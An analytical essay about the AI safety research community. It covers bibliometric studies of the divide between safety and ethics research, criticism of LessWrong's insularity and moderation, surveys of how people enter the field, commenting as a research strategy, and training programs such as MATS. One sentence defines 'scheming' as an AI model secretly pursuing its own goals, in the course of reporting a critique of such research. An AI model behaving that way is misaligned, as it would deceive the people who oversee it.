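AI ethics is the neighboring field that people most often accuse alignment researchers of ignoring. It concentrates on harms that AI already causes, such as unfair decisions about loans or jobs. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from two major ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from laboratories and individual researchers. The language model GPT-6 Luna gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how much it engaged with the other field and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

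On this basis they classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, they put 72 under "compartmentalized coexistence", in which researchers acknowledge the other field but keep to their own agenda. They counted 59 serious attempts to connect the fields and 32 attempts to discredit the other side. Ethics papers were more likely to be hostile, and safety papers were more likely to fall into either of the friendlier groups.

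The 95.4% figure overstates deliberate disengagement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, but a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions them. A researcher who has found a faster way to test an image classifier has no particular reason to bring up a dispute between two research communities. It would help to have the same figure for other pairs of neighboring fields, which might also be above 90%. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did find that both fields were concerned with transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, so the two had shared topics to discuss.

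Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both, probably because it excludes collaborations with people who work in both fields.

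Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had matched keywords from both the safety and ethics lists. The gap between the two fields is also smaller when indirect co-authorship is counted. Within five co-authorship links, a safety researcher can reach 16.9% of ethics researchers on average, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors control 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. The figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the field labels. Most of this dependence therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people write papers with many others.

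Both studies leave out forum posts, so they can't show the effect of any forum rule. But they make it less likely that the forums' rules are the main cause of the separation, because ethics researchers also work mostly with one another, and they have never needed LessWrong's approval to publish.

### The dispute over insularity

Critics of the field usually object to more than its websites. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, an AI publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who share funders, offices, friends and sometimes partners. The article accepts that this is efficient, but argues that people in such a group can mistake agreement for truth and that a few ideas can dominate.

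Some of its examples concern research that outsiders might have improved. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability avoided mainstream academic venues and reinvented existing methods. Another group compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI model secretly pursues its own goals, to ape-language research from 50 years ago. They thought people who already expected an AI to go rogue might read too much into its behavior, as the earlier researchers had with their apes.

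David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has criticized LessWrong on the site itself, writing that some claims made there led established academics to conclude that its users were at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know very little but are very confident. In 2023 he listed reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues, including that they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to. None of these reasons is a forum rule, but having somewhere else to publish must make it easier to avoid learning how to write academic papers.

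Transformer also describes the forums' discussions as detailed, quick and in good faith, and says that traditional venues rarely offer anything similar.

Defenders of these forums usually say that well-argued dissent does well there, and Raemon based this claim on his experience as a moderator. For example, attacks on interpretability and AI control featured prominently in LessWrong's annual review. However, the EA Forum comments with the highest agreement scores defended the leaders of effective altruism.

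Both attacks concerned which safety research is worth doing. LessWrong's screening is probably harder on people who dispute the danger itself. Moderators can reject a first post for failing to address earlier discussion, and objections to the basic assumptions have been discussed the most. A newcomer who doubts that an AI would resist being switched off has to deal with more than fifteen years of replies, while one who thinks interpretability researchers are using the wrong method can say something new about last month's results. Some of those replies are good, so the rule may save everyone a lot of time.

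Someone could test the defense that good dissent does well by collecting posts that reject a core assumption and posts that defend it, removing the authors' names, and asking people outside the community to rate the arguments. If the defense is right, posts with similar ratings should have similar karma. LessWrong publishes most of what its moderators reject, so the sample could include dissent that never reached the voters. The raters should include both believers and skeptics, since outsiders have opinions about AI risk too.

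### How people enter the field

The most detailed evidence about recruitment comes from Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of about 200 people, which covered other long-term risks as well as AI safety. Open Philanthropy guessed that the typical respondent had spent about three hours on the survey.

Respondents first explained how they had come to their work. They then listed whatever had most increased their expected positive impact, compared with people of similar ability and background, and picked the four most important factors. They saw a list of 34 organizations, works and places for discussion only after that. They answered "How did this influence affect you?" for each item, on a scale from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot".

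Organizations got 60–70% of the credit that respondents gave to the 34 items; books, blogs and other writing got 20–30%, and places for discussion got 10–20%. That last category included local and university groups as well as forums, so the forums' own share was smaller. Respondents could also name individuals among their four factors. Open Philanthropy estimated the split by that measure at roughly 40% for organizations, 30% for specific people, 15% for writing and 10% for places for discussion.

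80,000 Hours, CEA and local groups ranked near the top by every method the organization used. LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality were in a second tier, which did well on some measures and much less well on others. The Center owed its place partly to workshops and a summer fellowship that it ran with MIRI.

These results probably understate what LessWrong contributed. Open Philanthropy counted Yudkowsky's writing, which was in the top tier, separately from LessWrong, although much of it had appeared there. Someone who met a mentor in LessWrong's comments would also probably credit the mentor rather than the site. The answers also depended on how the survey asked about influences. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth left an influence out of the four factors they named themselves, then ranked it above one of those four after seeing the list.

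Open Philanthropy reported that a personal contact played some part in 36% of respondents' first encounters with these ideas, and that no individual was responsible for more than two of those encounters. About 4% of respondents first met the ideas in a class. Local groups had a large influence later on, but the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard got 40–55% of all the credit that went to groups. A field that recruits heavily from four universities may have a narrow range of backgrounds whatever its forums' moderators do.

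Surveys of the effective altruism movement are much larger, but they cover many people who will never work on AI. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* had about ten times as many respondents, who each chose one answer for where they had first heard of effective altruism. Personal contacts accounted for 16.3% and 80,000 Hours for 12.8%. In the *EA Survey 2022*, these figures were 22.6% and 13.5%, and LessWrong had become a less common answer. LessWrong had been one of the top three sources in an early survey, but its organizers had advertised that survey on LessWrong.

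How people first hear about effective altruism affects who joins. In 2022, 18.4% of men had first heard of it from a personal contact, compared with 30.2% of women, non-binary people and those who described their gender in another way. A movement that relied more on websites and less on personal contacts might therefore recruit a larger proportion of men.

LessWrong's own surveys add little about careers. Jacobs (2020), in *2020 LessWrong Demographics Survey Results*, reported on an unofficial one with only 61 respondents.

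### People the surveys miss

Respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey had typically first encountered these ideas in 2015, and Eli Rose thought that most of the influences they described dated from 2015 to 2018. The Alignment Forum had barely opened by the end of that period, and agreement votes, automatic rate limits and the stricter screening of 2023 came years later. Some of the credit that respondents gave LessWrong must therefore belong to the declining, barely moderated site of 2015 and 2016. The survey asked separately about LessWrong before and after 2017, so the answers could show whether people valued the relaunched site more, but the published ranking combines the two periods.

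The survey also mostly recorded what Rose called "success stories". In the example of 100 visitors to LessWrong, it could reach at most the 34 who stayed. Some of the 66 who left would never have joined the field, but others might have become good researchers if someone had answered their first question. The survey would give the same result whether the site had driven away 30 potential researchers or none.

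In 2020, Rethink Priorities asked effective altruists what had had a negative effect on their involvement, and 57.5% chose "None of the above", but anyone the movement had thoroughly put off had little reason to fill in the survey. The answers of those who stayed still offer some hints about those who left. With some exceptions, respondents reported negative feelings and effects more often for organizations and writing associated with the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, than for other items on the list.

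LessWrong has a record of everyone whose first post it rejected. It could ask a few hundred of them a year later what they were working on, and compare their answers with those of people whose first posts had only just met the standard for acceptance. If the two groups were equally likely to be doing alignment research, the rejections probably hadn't kept many researchers out of the field.

### Commenting as a way of doing research

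In *Forum participation as a research strategy* (July 2019), Wei Dai recommended forum participation as a way into research that required no application. Dai's best ideas had come from taking part in mailing lists and forums, including SL4, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. But Dai was embarrassed to tell people that the work of an "independent researcher" was mostly commenting on other people's posts.

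Dai decided that the embarrassment was misplaced. Commenting felt more like play than work. People who read a post intending to reply soon notice what they don't know, and the fear of asking a stupid question gives them a good reason to find out. A contest on the forum had led Dai to catch up on a line of research. An argument written for one thread sometimes applied much more widely, and following many threads made it easier to combine ideas. Dai's example was updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Commenting also taught Dai what other researchers believed, which made it easier to explain new ideas to them.

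Dai suggested that organizations pay people to do this, but acknowledged possibly being unusual in finding it so easy. One reader agreed that commenting suited alignment, which seemed to lack ideas more than papers. But in many fields, the reader wrote, ideas are common and the useful work is showing that one is viable, which can take a lot of time alone. Long comment exchanges are also unpleasant for later readers. Dai accepted that the advice wasn't for everyone. The reader's objection is probably stronger now than in 2019, because much more alignment research consists of experiments on large models.

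LessWrong's rules have also made this route harder for beginners. Dai expected people who struggled to write good comments to improve with practice, but anyone who practices by posting many mediocre comments will soon run into the automatic rate limits.

Training programs offer a more direct route into alignment research. ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) connects people early in their careers with mentors. According to Transformer, applications to MATS rose about 20-fold in three years, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's.

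These figures measure how many people want to enter the field this way, but not how many do, because applications can rise 20-fold while the number of places hardly changes. Programs have probably replaced commenting as the usual first step for someone who wants a job in alignment, since a mentor can teach and vouch for them. But there must now be far more rejected applicants than three years ago, and the forums are still open to them.

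A good record on a forum may also help people get hired. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose applicants for a new team, told Transformer that a stranger from the internet needs vetting, while someone Altair already knows is much easier to take on. A stranger can become known by posting good comments on a forum for years.

Training programs may affect the range of views differently from forums, because a trainee usually works on something a mentor already knows about, while a commenter can work on anything somebody is willing to discuss. MATS also shares a small group of donors with much of the field. Researchers in natural language processing have complained that interpretability trainees reinvented methods, so having a mentor evidently doesn't guarantee contact with neighboring fields.

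The trainees have also brought about some contact by needing advisers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that this demand had pushed some academics in natural language processing to take up interpretability themselves, explaining that "students need advisors" and "funders need grant recipients."
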